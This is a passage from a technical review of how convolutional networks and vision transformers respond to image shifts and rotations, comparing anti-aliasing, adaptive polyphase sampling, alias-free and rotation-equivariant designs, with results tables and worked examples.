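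The drop from 57% to 19% probably overstates the conflict, because Sun and colleagues searched for harmful rotations with gradients. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left the ordinary network with 63% accuracy and the noise-trained network with 33%, but grid search reduced both to almost zero. Noise training may only make it easier for a gradient attack to increase the loss.

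Their remedy is to train on a weighted sum of four losses, one each for unaltered pictures, noise, warps and affine changes. At each step, the method updates the weights to keep the weighted losses close to one another while holding overall robustness at a set level. The aim is a Pareto-optimal network, which can't improve on any of the four without getting worse on another. On CIFAR-10, the method beat equal weights by only 0.5 to 2 points on each attack. The benefit was larger when training used stronger noise. With equal weights, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 56%, while one setting of the Pareto method kept it at 80% and gained 16 points under affine changes but lost 5 points under noise.

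### Whether the conflict is inherent

The conflict is far milder on real pictures than in the toy data. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on whichever attack was worse for each digit, with shifts of up to three pixels, as in the theorem. Its average error over the two attacks was 12%, compared with a minimum of 42.5% on the theorem's data. Specialised networks averaged 7%, so training on both attacks still added about 5 points of error.

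On CIFAR-10, at least part of the accuracy loss came from training. The specialists averaged about 77% accuracy, and the best jointly trained network reached 73%. Tramèr and Boneh note that a program could reach 77% by checking for the black corners that a rotation leaves and passing the picture to the right specialist. Their network didn't learn this trick, which wouldn't work for crop shifts or combined attacks. The jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they had the capacity to handle both attacks there and failed only on new pictures. More training data might narrow that gap.

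The conflict is therefore inherent in some artificial data, but for photographs it seems to come mostly from limited data and imperfect training. None of the joint-training experiments used full-size ImageNet pictures or a large current network, so the remaining loss of a few points could be smaller or larger in those settings.

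## Architecture experiments: anti-aliasing and exactly shift-invariant convolutional networks

Strides make a CNN sensitive to shifts, so the most direct remedy is to leave them out. Azulay and Weiss trained two small CNNs on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, and shifts never changed the predictions of the one without strides. Leaving out strides takes too much computation for larger pictures, however. A network with a total stride of 32 reduces a 224 × 224 picture to 7 × 7 = 49 positions, while a network without strides computes all 50,176 positions in every layer. Most researchers have therefore kept the strides and changed how the network subsamples.

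### Blurring before each stride

BlurPool, which Zhang introduced in 2019, adds a blur just before each subsampling step. In max pooling, the blur goes between taking the maximum and subsampling. BlurPool replaces a stride-two convolution with a stride-one convolution, followed by a ReLU, a blur and subsampling. The blur has fixed weights, so it adds no learned parameters.

The earlier row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 shows how a longer blur brings the two outputs closer together. Here the row wraps around at its ends, and the blur weights are divided by their sum.

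| Blur weights | Output for the original row | Output after moving one left | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0.625, 0.875, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 |

The main drawback is extra computation. A convolution that used to skip positions now computes all of them, which is four times as many at a stride of two. Zhang therefore left the first strided convolution unchanged in the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet networks, so some aliasing remains there.

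On CIFAR-10, Zhang trained a VGG network with and without random shifts and tested it with cyclic shifts. The table gives percentages.

| Blur | Consistency, no shifts in training | Accuracy on shifted pictures | Consistency, shifts in training | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.1 | 87.4 | 96.6 | 93.8 |
| 3 weights | 93.9 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 weights | 96.3 | 92.6 | 98.4 | 93.2 |
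| 7 weights | 98.1 | 93.0 | 98.8 | 93.2 |

A network with the longest blur, trained without shifted images, was more consistent than an ordinary network trained with them. For a network trained with shifted images, the same blur raised consistency by about two points and lowered accuracy by about half a point.

On ImageNet, blurs with two, three and five weights raised the consistency of a ResNet-50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because a blur removes information. For comparison, doubling the number of layers raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. The blur also made labels slightly more stable under changes other than shifts. In short clips of a single picture that gradually tilts, rotates, changes size or becomes noisy, the label changed between consecutive frames 6.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% without the blur.

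Azulay and Weiss then ran their one-pixel tests on versions of three modern CNNs that included the five-weight blur. When they placed a small picture in a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. When they moved the crop window instead, the rate was close to zero for typical pictures but reached 20% for the least typical ones. They attribute these label changes to the nonlinear functions that follow the blur.

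### Blurs that adapt to the picture

A fixed blur strong enough to remove the finest detail in a feature map also removes coarser detail that the stride would have preserved. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, have the network learn the blur instead. A small convolutional layer predicts a separate filter for each position in each of eight groups of feature maps. The filter weights are positive and add to one, so each filter computes a weighted average. After training, the filters blurred more around fine textures and contours and less in smooth backgrounds.

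The table shows results for ResNet-101 on ImageNet, in percent.

| Blur | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.7 | 90.6 |
| Fixed, 3 × 3 | 78.4 | 91.6 |
| Fixed, 5 × 5 | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| Adaptive, 3 × 3 | 79.0 | 91.8 |
| Adaptive, 5 × 5 | 78.6 | 92.2 |

Compared with a fixed blur of the same size, the adaptive blur gains 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy but only 0.2 to 0.4 points of consistency. Its main benefit is therefore preserving useful detail. It can't guarantee invariance, because a filter may put nearly all its weight on the central pixel and hardly blur.

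*Frequency Pooling*, by a different Zhang (2021), replaces the blur with an ideal low-pass filter. The layer takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, discards frequencies too high for the smaller map to represent, and transforms the rest back. The paper proves that one such layer is equivariant to cyclic shifts if the smaller maps are interpolated back to full size before they are compared. The guarantee may fail when a network stacks several of these layers with nonlinear functions between them.

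### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a way to subsample that gives the same values after a whole-pixel shift, instead of merely similar ones. At a stride of two, there are four possible sampling grids: even or odd rows combined with even or odd columns. An ordinary layer always uses the same grid. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) looks at the values on all four and keeps the grid with the largest L2 norm:

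$$y_{\text{APS}} = y_{ab}, \qquad (a,b)=\arg\max_{i,j\in\{0,1\}} \|y_{ij}\|_2$$

Here yᵢⱼ contains the values on one grid across all feature maps. A stride of s gives s² grids to compare.

A single row has only two grids at a stride of two, as in this example with a cyclic shift:

```
                   row             two grids          kept
original           3 9 4 8 1 7     3 4 1    9 8 7     9 8 7
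moved one right    7 3 9 4 8 1     7 9 8    3 4 1     7 9 8
```

The shift moves the values 9, 8 and 7 from one grid to the other, but they still have the larger norm. APS therefore keeps the same values both times, in the same cyclic order. A ReLU preserves this match, so the next layer receives an exact, shifted copy of its earlier input. The argument repeats at every stride, and global average pooling removes the remaining shift at the end. The label can't change, whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network has 100% consistency.

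This argument holds only if the size of the map is divisible by the stride, since otherwise the wrap-around mixes the grids, and if no two grids tie for the largest norm. On ImageNet, ties affected two pictures out of 50,000 in one network and ten in another.

Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 networks without random shifts. The table gives percentages.

| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 consistency, cyclic | CIFAR-10 consistency, black filling | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet consistency, cyclic |
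| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 64.9 | 80.4 |
| Blur, 5 × 5 | 94.3 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 66.9 | 87.9 |
| APS | 94.0 | 100 | 95.1 | 67.1 | 100 |
| APS and blur | 94.5 | 100 | 96.3 | 67.5 | 99.98 |

APS did not reduce accuracy, and it was much more consistent than blurring under cyclic shifts. In the "black filling" column, where the networks used ordinary zero padding and the shifts brought in black pixels at the edge, APS alone was no better than a blur. Changes at the border spread through the layers and may also change which grid has the largest norm. The gap on ImageNet is large partly because the networks were trained without the usual random crops.

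APS's consistency guarantee also holds for images unlike those in the training set. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 98% to 89% for the blurred network and from 98% to 85% for an ordinary network trained on random shifts. It stayed at 100% with APS. All the networks were only 45% to 48% accurate on these images, so the APS networks often gave an image and its shifted copies the same wrong label.

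The L2 norm is one way to choose a grid. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes the general method, which is to score each grid with a function unaffected by shifts and then choose a grid by score. In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a small CNN to do the scoring. Their method also reached 100% consistency, 3.3 points above earlier methods, in semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) extends APS to networks that shrink a picture and then enlarge it, and tests them on reconstructing medical scans.

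Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, use a single reference point instead of comparing grids. Their layer finds the maximum of the feature map and describes the map as a sum of smooth wave patterns centred there. It keeps only the coarser patterns to make the map smaller. A cyclic shift moves the maximum and the patterns together, so the description stays the same. They report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a rotated version of MNIST. They claim invariance to arbitrary shifts but prove it only for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. After a half-pixel shift, the maximum may move to a different feature.

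### Removing aliasing completely

A half-pixel shift creates new pixel values that were not on any of the original grids, so the APS guarantee doesn't cover it. Michaeli and colleagues cover fractional shifts with the alias-free convnet (AFC), a version of ConvNeXt in which they changed every layer that could cause aliasing:

1. Convolutions wrap around at the edges.
2. An ideal filter removes every wave that is too fine for the coming stride.
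3. A quadratic function, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², replaces ConvNeXt's usual nonlinear function, with learned coefficients for each feature map.
4. The network enlarges the map before applying the quadratic, then filters the result and shrinks it back.
5. Normalisation divides the whole layer by one standard deviation instead of using a different one for each pixel, in line with the condition that Scanvic and colleagues later proved.

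A quadratic activation at most doubles a signal's highest frequency, so a grid with twice as many samples in each direction can represent the result, whereas no finite grid can represent the output of a ReLU. The filter then removes the frequencies that are too high for the original grid.

A polynomial without the finer grid is not always enough for exact shift invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that a one-pixel shift does not change the sum of any whole-number power of the samples left after ideal blurring and subsampling. The claim holds for squares but not for cubes. For example, a wave with the samples 1, −0.5 and −0.5 has the samples 0.5, 0.5 and −1 after such a shift. The squares add up to 1.5 both times, but the sum of the cubes changes from 0.75 to −0.75.

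Michaeli and colleagues trained ConvNeXt, a version of ConvNeXt with APS, and the AFC on ImageNet, then searched for the worst cyclic shift of each image. One search used whole-pixel shifts and another used half-pixel shifts, both up to about 31 pixels. A third used various fractional shifts of up to one pixel. Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst shift in half-pixel steps | Worst shift of up to one pixel | Training time | Time per picture |
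| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 84 h | 1.4 ms |
| With APS | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 76.3 | 93 h | 1.6 ms |
| AFC | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 418 h | 9.2 ms |

APS removes the loss from whole-pixel shifts with little downside, but it does slightly worse than the ordinary network under the small fractional shifts. The AFC has the same accuracy in every column because none of these shifts can change its output, so a finer search would not lower it either. It is about one point less accurate on unaltered pictures and takes five times as long to train as ConvNeXt and over six times as long to run. Michaeli and colleagues expect specialised GPU code for the enlarging and filtering steps to reduce the training time considerably.

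With every anti-aliasing change except the finer grid for the quadratic, consistency under random whole-pixel shifts rose from 94.8% to 97.0%. Adding the finer grid raised it to 100%. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the new normalisation, which no longer divides each pixel by its own standard deviation. That division acts as an extra nonlinear function, so removing it probably makes the network less expressive.

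The guarantee requires cyclic shifts and ideal interpolation, but some real shifts come close. Moving an object across a uniform background, such as Michaeli and colleagues' example of a retinal scan on black, gives the same picture as a cyclic shift, as long as the object stays in the frame. Turning a 360° panoramic camera also produces a horizontal cyclic shift. Under crop shifts of two pixels or more, the AFC kept more accuracy than the other networks, though the guarantee does not cover these shifts.

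### Global average pooling in older networks

All these guarantees assume the network ends in global average pooling. Older networks such as VGG-16 instead pass the last feature map to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position. The predicted label can therefore change even if every feature map shifts perfectly with the picture.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, from April 2026, tested three changes to VGG-16 on 160 ImageNet classes. The researchers kept the pretrained convolutional layers fixed and trained only the new layers. The first change, "Final", replaces the large fully connected layers with global average pooling and one small layer. The second, "Multi", averages the feature maps after every pooling layer and combines the averages. The third, "Flat", adds similar averages but also keeps position-dependent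 information. The tests shifted images by up to 50 pixels in each direction and filled the gaps with copies of the same image, so the shifts were in effect cyclic.

| Design | Trained weights | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with no shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5,243,040 | 64% | 0.09 |
| Final | 82,080 | 66.4% | 0.06 |
| Multi | 235,680 | 63.6% | 0.05 |
| Flat | 5,478,560 | 67% | 0.09 |

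The paper's summary presents together a 98% cut in trained weights, which comes from Final, and a fall in the loss from 0.09 to 0.05, which comes from Multi. The paper defines the loss as a difference in accuracy, so adding it to the mean accuracy gives the accuracy on unshifted pictures, which is about 69% for Multi and 73% for the original. Multi therefore loses less under shifts partly because it is less accurate to begin with. Final is the clearer improvement, with about 72% accuracy on unshifted pictures and a smaller loss than the original.

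None of the designs improved on the original for rotated or rescaled pictures. Accuracy fell steadily in every network as rotation increased to 20°. At 20°, the original and Flat were still above 62%, while Multi did worst. Averaging over positions discards the layout of the features, and that layout may help a network recognise a tilted object. Rescaling also lowered every design's accuracy, though the original and Flat did slightly better on shrunken pictures.

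### Networks with built-in rotation symmetry

Making a network respond predictably to rotation requires different filters. A group-equivariant CNN (G-CNN) applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart, and often in mirrored versions as well. If the image is rotated by 90°, the next copy of the filter detects the pattern that the previous copy detected before. The network preserves this orientation information from layer to layer. If it averages over the orientations at the end, a 90° rotation leaves the label unchanged.

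This guarantee covers only rotations between the four orientations, so it doesn't apply to a 10° tilt. Harmonic networks are designed for all angles. Their filter weights follow a wave around the centre of the filter, so rotating the input pattern changes the phase of the response but not its strength. On a pixel grid, this is only approximately true for most angles.

According to *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, the input size determines whether a stride breaks this symmetry. A stride of two breaks it in the earlier example with four positions, but in a row of five it keeps the first, third and fifth, which a half turn maps onto one another. Networks whose strides broke the symmetry became less equivariant during training and generalised significantly worse to orientations they hadn't seen. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed exactly equivariant subsampling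 for shifts and extended it to rotations. In *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing*, blurring before subsampling improved equivariance and accuracy on rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested such networks with rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They report the average share of transformations that produce a wrong label, counting only pictures that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. A lower average does not guarantee better worst-case accuracy. The oriented response network in the table rotates its filters during convolution.

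| Dataset | Network | Rotations | Shifts | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary CNN | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| | G-CNN | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| | Harmonic network | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| | G-CNN version | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| | Oriented response version | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

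The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks, even against small rotations that their symmetry doesn't cover. The harmonic network did worst on MNIST, although it is the only one designed for rotations by any angle, and most of its failures came from shifts. On ImageNet, the differences were about one point in either direction.

The CIFAR-10 failure rates are suspiciously high. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, a random rotation of up to 30° combined with a shift gave a wrong label only 39% of the time. Dumont and colleagues' ResNet-44 also failed on fewer than 20% of the transformations for every bird picture, but was not this stable for any other class. They conclude that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. A network that labelled most transformed pictures "bird" would produce the same pattern, so a fault in how they prepared the transformed pictures is another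 possible explanation. The gap between the two networks on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for rotation equivariance.

In the stricter 775-point grid search by Yang and colleagues, built-in symmetry helped less than changes to training did. With ordinary training, a G-CNN had a grid accuracy of 25% on SVHN, only about six points above an ordinary ResNet. Training with random rotations raised the G-CNN to 85%, about two points above a ResNet trained the same way. The penalty for changes in the output brought the ordinary ResNet to 91%.

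Yang and colleagues also tested two networks that try to undo a transformation before classifying the picture. On SVHN, the spatial transformer had a grid accuracy of 37% with ordinary training and 79% with random rotations. The equivariant transformer had 13% with ordinary training and 84% with random rotations. On CIFAR-10, the G-CNN's design helped more, but the G-CNN still did no better than an ordinary network trained with the penalty. They did not combine the penalty with a G-CNN, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

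## Comparison experiments: vision transformers and convolutional networks

Experiments have found vision transformers less robust than CNNs to some kinds of shift, but not to shifts in general. Two features of their design could make them more sensitive. A CNN shrinks its feature maps gradually, usually by a factor of two at a time, whereas a vision transformer takes its largest stride in the first step, when it cuts the image into patches. Several later parts of the transformer also depend on where a patch is.

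### Which parts of a transformer break shift-equivariance

A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers. The network turns them into a token, the list of numbers that represents the patch from then on. Each entry of the token is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. When the picture moves one pixel to the right, 240 of the patch's 256 pixels stay in the patch but shift by one place, so their values are multiplied by different weights than before.

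A row of eight pixels shows the effect. The patches are four pixels long, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the shifts are cyclic.

```
                    patches                tokens
original            0 0 0 5 | 5 0 0 0      20    5
moved one right     0 0 0 0 | 5 5 0 0       0   15
moved four right    5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5       5   20
```

The one-pixel shift changes both tokens and lowers their average from 12.5 to 7.5, while a shift by a whole patch only swaps the tokens. With 16-pixel patches, one in 256 whole-pixel shifts moves the image by whole patches in both directions. A CNN with a total stride of 32 is guaranteed to be stable only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, which are one in 1,024, so stride size alone doesn't make transformers worse.

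Position codes remove the guarantee even for shifts by whole patches. An absolute code is a learned list of numbers that the network adds to the token at a given position, so a token that moves gets a different code. Relative codes depend only on the distance between two tokens, which a shift normally preserves. A cyclic shift can change this distance. In a row of four tokens, the first and last are three places apart, but a cyclic shift by one place makes them neighbours. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, therefore measure distance as if the ends of the row were joined.

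Many transformers also save computation in ways that depend on a fixed grid. Window attention lets a token exchange information only with other tokens in its window, and a shift that isn't a multiple of the window size changes which tokens share a window. Patch merging combines neighbouring tokens into one. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that merging is the same operation as a strided convolution, so it is sensitive to shifts in the same way.

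Researchers disagree about whether the remaining parts are shift-equivariant, and each view is right for some shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) lists normalisation, attention across all tokens and the small fully connected networks inside each layer as shift-equivariant, while the *Alias-Free ViT* analysis says all three break equivariance. These parts handle every token alike, so if the tokens move by whole positions, the outputs do too. But a one-pixel shift is only a sixteenth of a patch, so even a perfectly equivariant patch step would move the tokens by a sixteenth of a position, and nonlinear functions don't preserve such fractional moves.

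| Part | Equivariant when tokens move by whole positions? | By a fraction of a position? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute position codes | No | No |
| Relative position codes | Yes, if distances wrap around | No |
| Attention across all tokens | Yes | No |
| Window attention, patch merging | Only for multiples of the window or group | No |
| Normalisation of each token separately | Yes | No |
| Fully connected networks applied to each token | Yes | No, because of aliasing |
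| Cross-covariance attention (explained below) | Yes | Yes |

### Head-to-head tests

The experiment closest to the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues is in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), which compared plain vision transformers with ResNets trained on the same datasets. These datasets ranged from 1.3 million to about 300 million images. The attacker could choose from 2,511 combinations of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 16 pixels for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which were 384 pixels wide.

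Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. Patch size is the likely cause, although larger patches also mean fewer tokens and less computation. The test combined shifts with large rotations. The rotations probably caused many of the failures, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in sensitivity to shifts alone. The networks also came from two research teams that used different training methods.

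Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks*, removed most such differences. They built one architecture and changed only the operation that mixes information between positions. The training was also the same, except for the batch size, the learning rate and one regularisation setting. They compared five operations:

- ordinary convolution with 7-by-7 filters
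- deformable convolution, which chooses its sampling points according to the picture
- two kinds of window attention, "shifted window" and "halo", the second of which adds a border to each window
- global attention, in which every token can draw on the whole picture

One experiment shifted ImageNet images by up to 64 pixels and measured how often each network's label stayed the same. The two networks using convolution were the most consistent, and the one using global attention was the least. Accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because in the three larger network sizes, ordinary convolution and global attention scored within 0.3 points of each other on unaltered images. Convolution therefore seems to give some protection against shifts. All five networks began with overlapping convolutions instead of separate patches, so the experiment compares their mixing operations but doesn't test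 the effect of cutting images into patches.

Convolutional networks need shifted training images too. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, tested convolutional networks with and without anti-aliasing, vision transformers and fully connected networks on large shifts. All lost some accuracy when trained without augmentation. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* examined ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet and found that augmenting with shifts alone provides most of the benefit of standard augmentation, even for ResNets.

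The transformer XCiT-Small lost about twice as much accuracy as the CNN ConvNeXt under worst-case cyclic shifts, although the two were equally accurate on unaltered images and ConvNeXt was tested on a wider range of shifts. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and they were trained differently. Gruver and colleagues studied 410 networks and found no significant difference between transformers and CNNs at equal accuracy, but they measured the average response to extremely small shifts.

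### Rotation

Neither convolution nor attention has any built-in tolerance of rotation, and the two families are closer here. Hu and colleagues rotated pictures by up to 45° in steps of 5°. Four of the five operations gave similar consistency, with halo attention slightly ahead above 30°. Deformable convolution was clearly the most consistent. It was no better than most of the others early in training, so it learned this tolerance from the data, probably helped by its adjustable sampling positions.

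Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, also found that both families do very poorly on rotated pictures. They added a module inspired by the way people mentally turn objects. Averaged over three datasets and several architectures, it reached a score of 0.743, compared with 0.626 for training on rotated pictures. (Their abstract calls these figures errors, but it treats the higher one as better, so they must be accuracies.)

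Position codes don't seem to be the main reason transformers struggle with large rotations. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a simple segmentation program that used the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer. It scored 0.762 on ordinary pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position codes scored 0.757, 0.757 and 0.436. Smaller rotations do less harm. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), the features of several pretrained encoders stayed similar up to about 30° and became less similar beyond that.

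Two designs build rotation symmetry into the transformer. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) covers rotations and mirror reflections. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) covers reflections and rotations by fixed fractions of a full turn. The last step of this second design has to turn equivariant features into an invariant label. The network passes on unchanged any features that stay the same when the image rotates. The other features form vectors that rotate with the image, and the network passes on only the length of each vector, which rotation doesn't change.

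*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) has the more modest goal of position codes that change only slightly under a small rotation.

### Choosing the patch grid from the picture

Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) makes a CNN invariant to cyclic shifts by letting the feature map determine which positions to keep. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to patches. A row with patches of length L can be cut in L different ways, depending on where the first patch starts. Their adaptive tokenisation tries them all and keeps the cut

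$$m^\star = \arg\max_{m\in\{0,\dots,L-1\}} F\big(X^{(m)}E\big)$$

where X with the index m contains the patches after moving the row by m pixels, E contains the weights that turn patches into tokens, and F is a score that ignores the order of the tokens, such as their overall size.

In the eight-pixel example, the four possible cuts of the original row give the token pairs (20, 5), (35, 0), (25, 0) and (15, 0). The largest is (35, 0). After the one-pixel shift, the same four pairs are available, some with their tokens swapped, and the largest is again (35, 0). This holds in general because a cyclic shift changes only the order of the candidates and the order of the tokens within them, so the same candidate is selected, barring ties.

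Rojas-Gomez and colleagues choose attention windows in the same way and use APS for patch merging. The tokens then move only by whole positions, and ordinary attention and normalisation preserve these shifts. The table gives consistency on ImageNet, in percent, for four transformers.

| Transformer | Cyclic shifts, ordinary | Cyclic shifts, adaptive | Crop shifts, ordinary | Crop shifts, adaptive |
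| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-T | 86.7 | 99.98 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| SwinV2-T | 87.7 | 99.98 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| CvT-13 | 86.9 | 100 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MViTv2-T | 90.0 | 100 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The guarantee raises consistency by 10 to 13 points under cyclic shifts but by less than one point under crop shifts, where new content at the edge can change which cut the model selects. On CIFAR-10 with black filling, the gain was 4 to 12 points, larger than under crop shifts. The ordinary transformers were less consistent there, perhaps because they learn less about shifts from a small dataset. The adaptive versions process 8% to 20% fewer images per second than the ordinary ones.

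The guarantee requires all the changes. Swin-T had a consistency of 83.3% on CIFAR-10 without any of them. Leaving out only the adaptive tokenisation gave 96.3%, only the adaptive windows 95.6%, and only the adaptive merging 94.6%. Adaptive tokenisation matters least here, probably because Swin starts with patches only four pixels wide and does most of its downsampling later.

Ding and colleagues make the choice before computing any tokens, with a method called polyphase anchoring:

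1. Divide the pixels into interleaved grids, each containing every 16th pixel in both directions. There are 256 such grids for 16-pixel patches.
2. Find the grid whose values have the largest norm.
3. Slide the picture cyclically until that grid falls on the top-left corners of the patches.
4. Cut the patches as usual.

The network computes the tokens once instead of once for every possible cut. The same procedure works for window attention. Ding and colleagues replace position codes with a small convolution that wraps around at the edges.

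In a worst-of-30 test, the attacker picked the most harmful of 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels for each of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. A small plain transformer fell from 75.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures to 53.8%. With polyphase anchoring, its accuracy under attack was 76.2%. Twins, a transformer with window attention, fell from 80.6% to 62.4% without anchoring. When the attacker had to use one shift for a whole batch of 64 pictures, the small plain transformer's accuracy was 69% or 70%, so most of the damage came from tailoring the shift to each picture.

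### The Alias-Free ViT

Choosing a grid works only for whole-pixel shifts. The alias-free transformer handles fractional shifts by filtering out detail before each stride, as the alias-free convnet does. A single stride of 16 would require a filter that removes every wave shorter than 32 pixels, and so most of the picture's detail. The design is therefore based on XCiT, which creates its tokens with a few convolutions with small strides, so each filter can remove less detail. The alias-free transformer also has no position codes. Removing them from the smallest XCiT raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%, probably because XCiT's convolutions already supply information about neighbouring positions.

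That leaves attention. From the tokens, the network computes three tables, Q, K and V, each with one row per position and one column per feature. Leaving out some scaling, the two kinds of attention are

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}\big)\,V, \qquad \text{cross-covariance: } V\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(K^{\top}Q\big)$$

Softmax is a nonlinear function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Ordinary attention applies it to a table that compares every position with every other, and a fractional shift changes that table in a complicated way. Cross-covariance attention applies it to a table that compares features, with the entries

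$$(K^{\top}Q)_{ij} = \sum_n K_{ni}\,Q_{nj}$$

The sum runs over all positions n, so the result no longer depends on position. For example, if one feature has the values 1, 2, 0, 0 and another has 3, 1, 0, 0, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. Moving both by one position gives 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0, 3, 1, 0, and the sum is still 5.

For a fractional shift δ, the proof splits each column into waves. The shift multiplies the wave of frequency ω by e^{iωδ} in both columns. By Parseval's theorem, the sum over positions equals a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies one column's wave by the complex conjugate of the other's. The two shift factors cancel, since e^{iωδ} · e^{−iωδ} = 1, so every entry stays the same. The input to softmax is therefore unchanged, and so is its output. The attention output mixes the columns of V in these unchanged proportions, and because those columns shift with the image,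 the attention output does too.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The worst case is taken over 169 cyclic shifts, either of up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps or of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst shift in half-pixel steps | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 h |
| With APS | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 h |
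| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 h |

For whole-pixel shifts, APS matches the worst-case accuracy of the alias-free version in a fifth of the training time. For shifts in half-pixel steps, the alias-free version is better by three points. The half-pixel test is also easy for APS, because an APS network gives the same output for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts produce at most four different outputs. A finer grid would probably find more failures.

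The alias-free transformer is nearly but not fully invariant, with a consistency of 99.5%, because it keeps a standard nonlinear function that causes a little aliasing. Replacing this function with polynomials, as in the alias-free convnet, raised the smallest version's consistency to almost 100% but lowered its accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%.

Built-in invariance didn't help XCiT-Small learn from less data. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the alias-free version was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one. It was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate when training started from ImageNet weights.

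### Averaging over grids and discarding position

Most pretrained transformers are too expensive to retrain in this way. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, leaves the network unchanged and runs it four times, once with the patch grid in its usual place and once each with the grid moved by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. The method then realigns and averages the four outputs.

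On street scenes, this raised a segmentation score from 52.9 to 53.5 and the time per picture from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.2, so about half of the gain came from averaging over shifts of any kind. Sixteen grid positions were hardly better than four. Ercan tested segmentation, depth estimation and image matching but not classification, and measured average performance, so the results don't show how much the method would help against an attacker.

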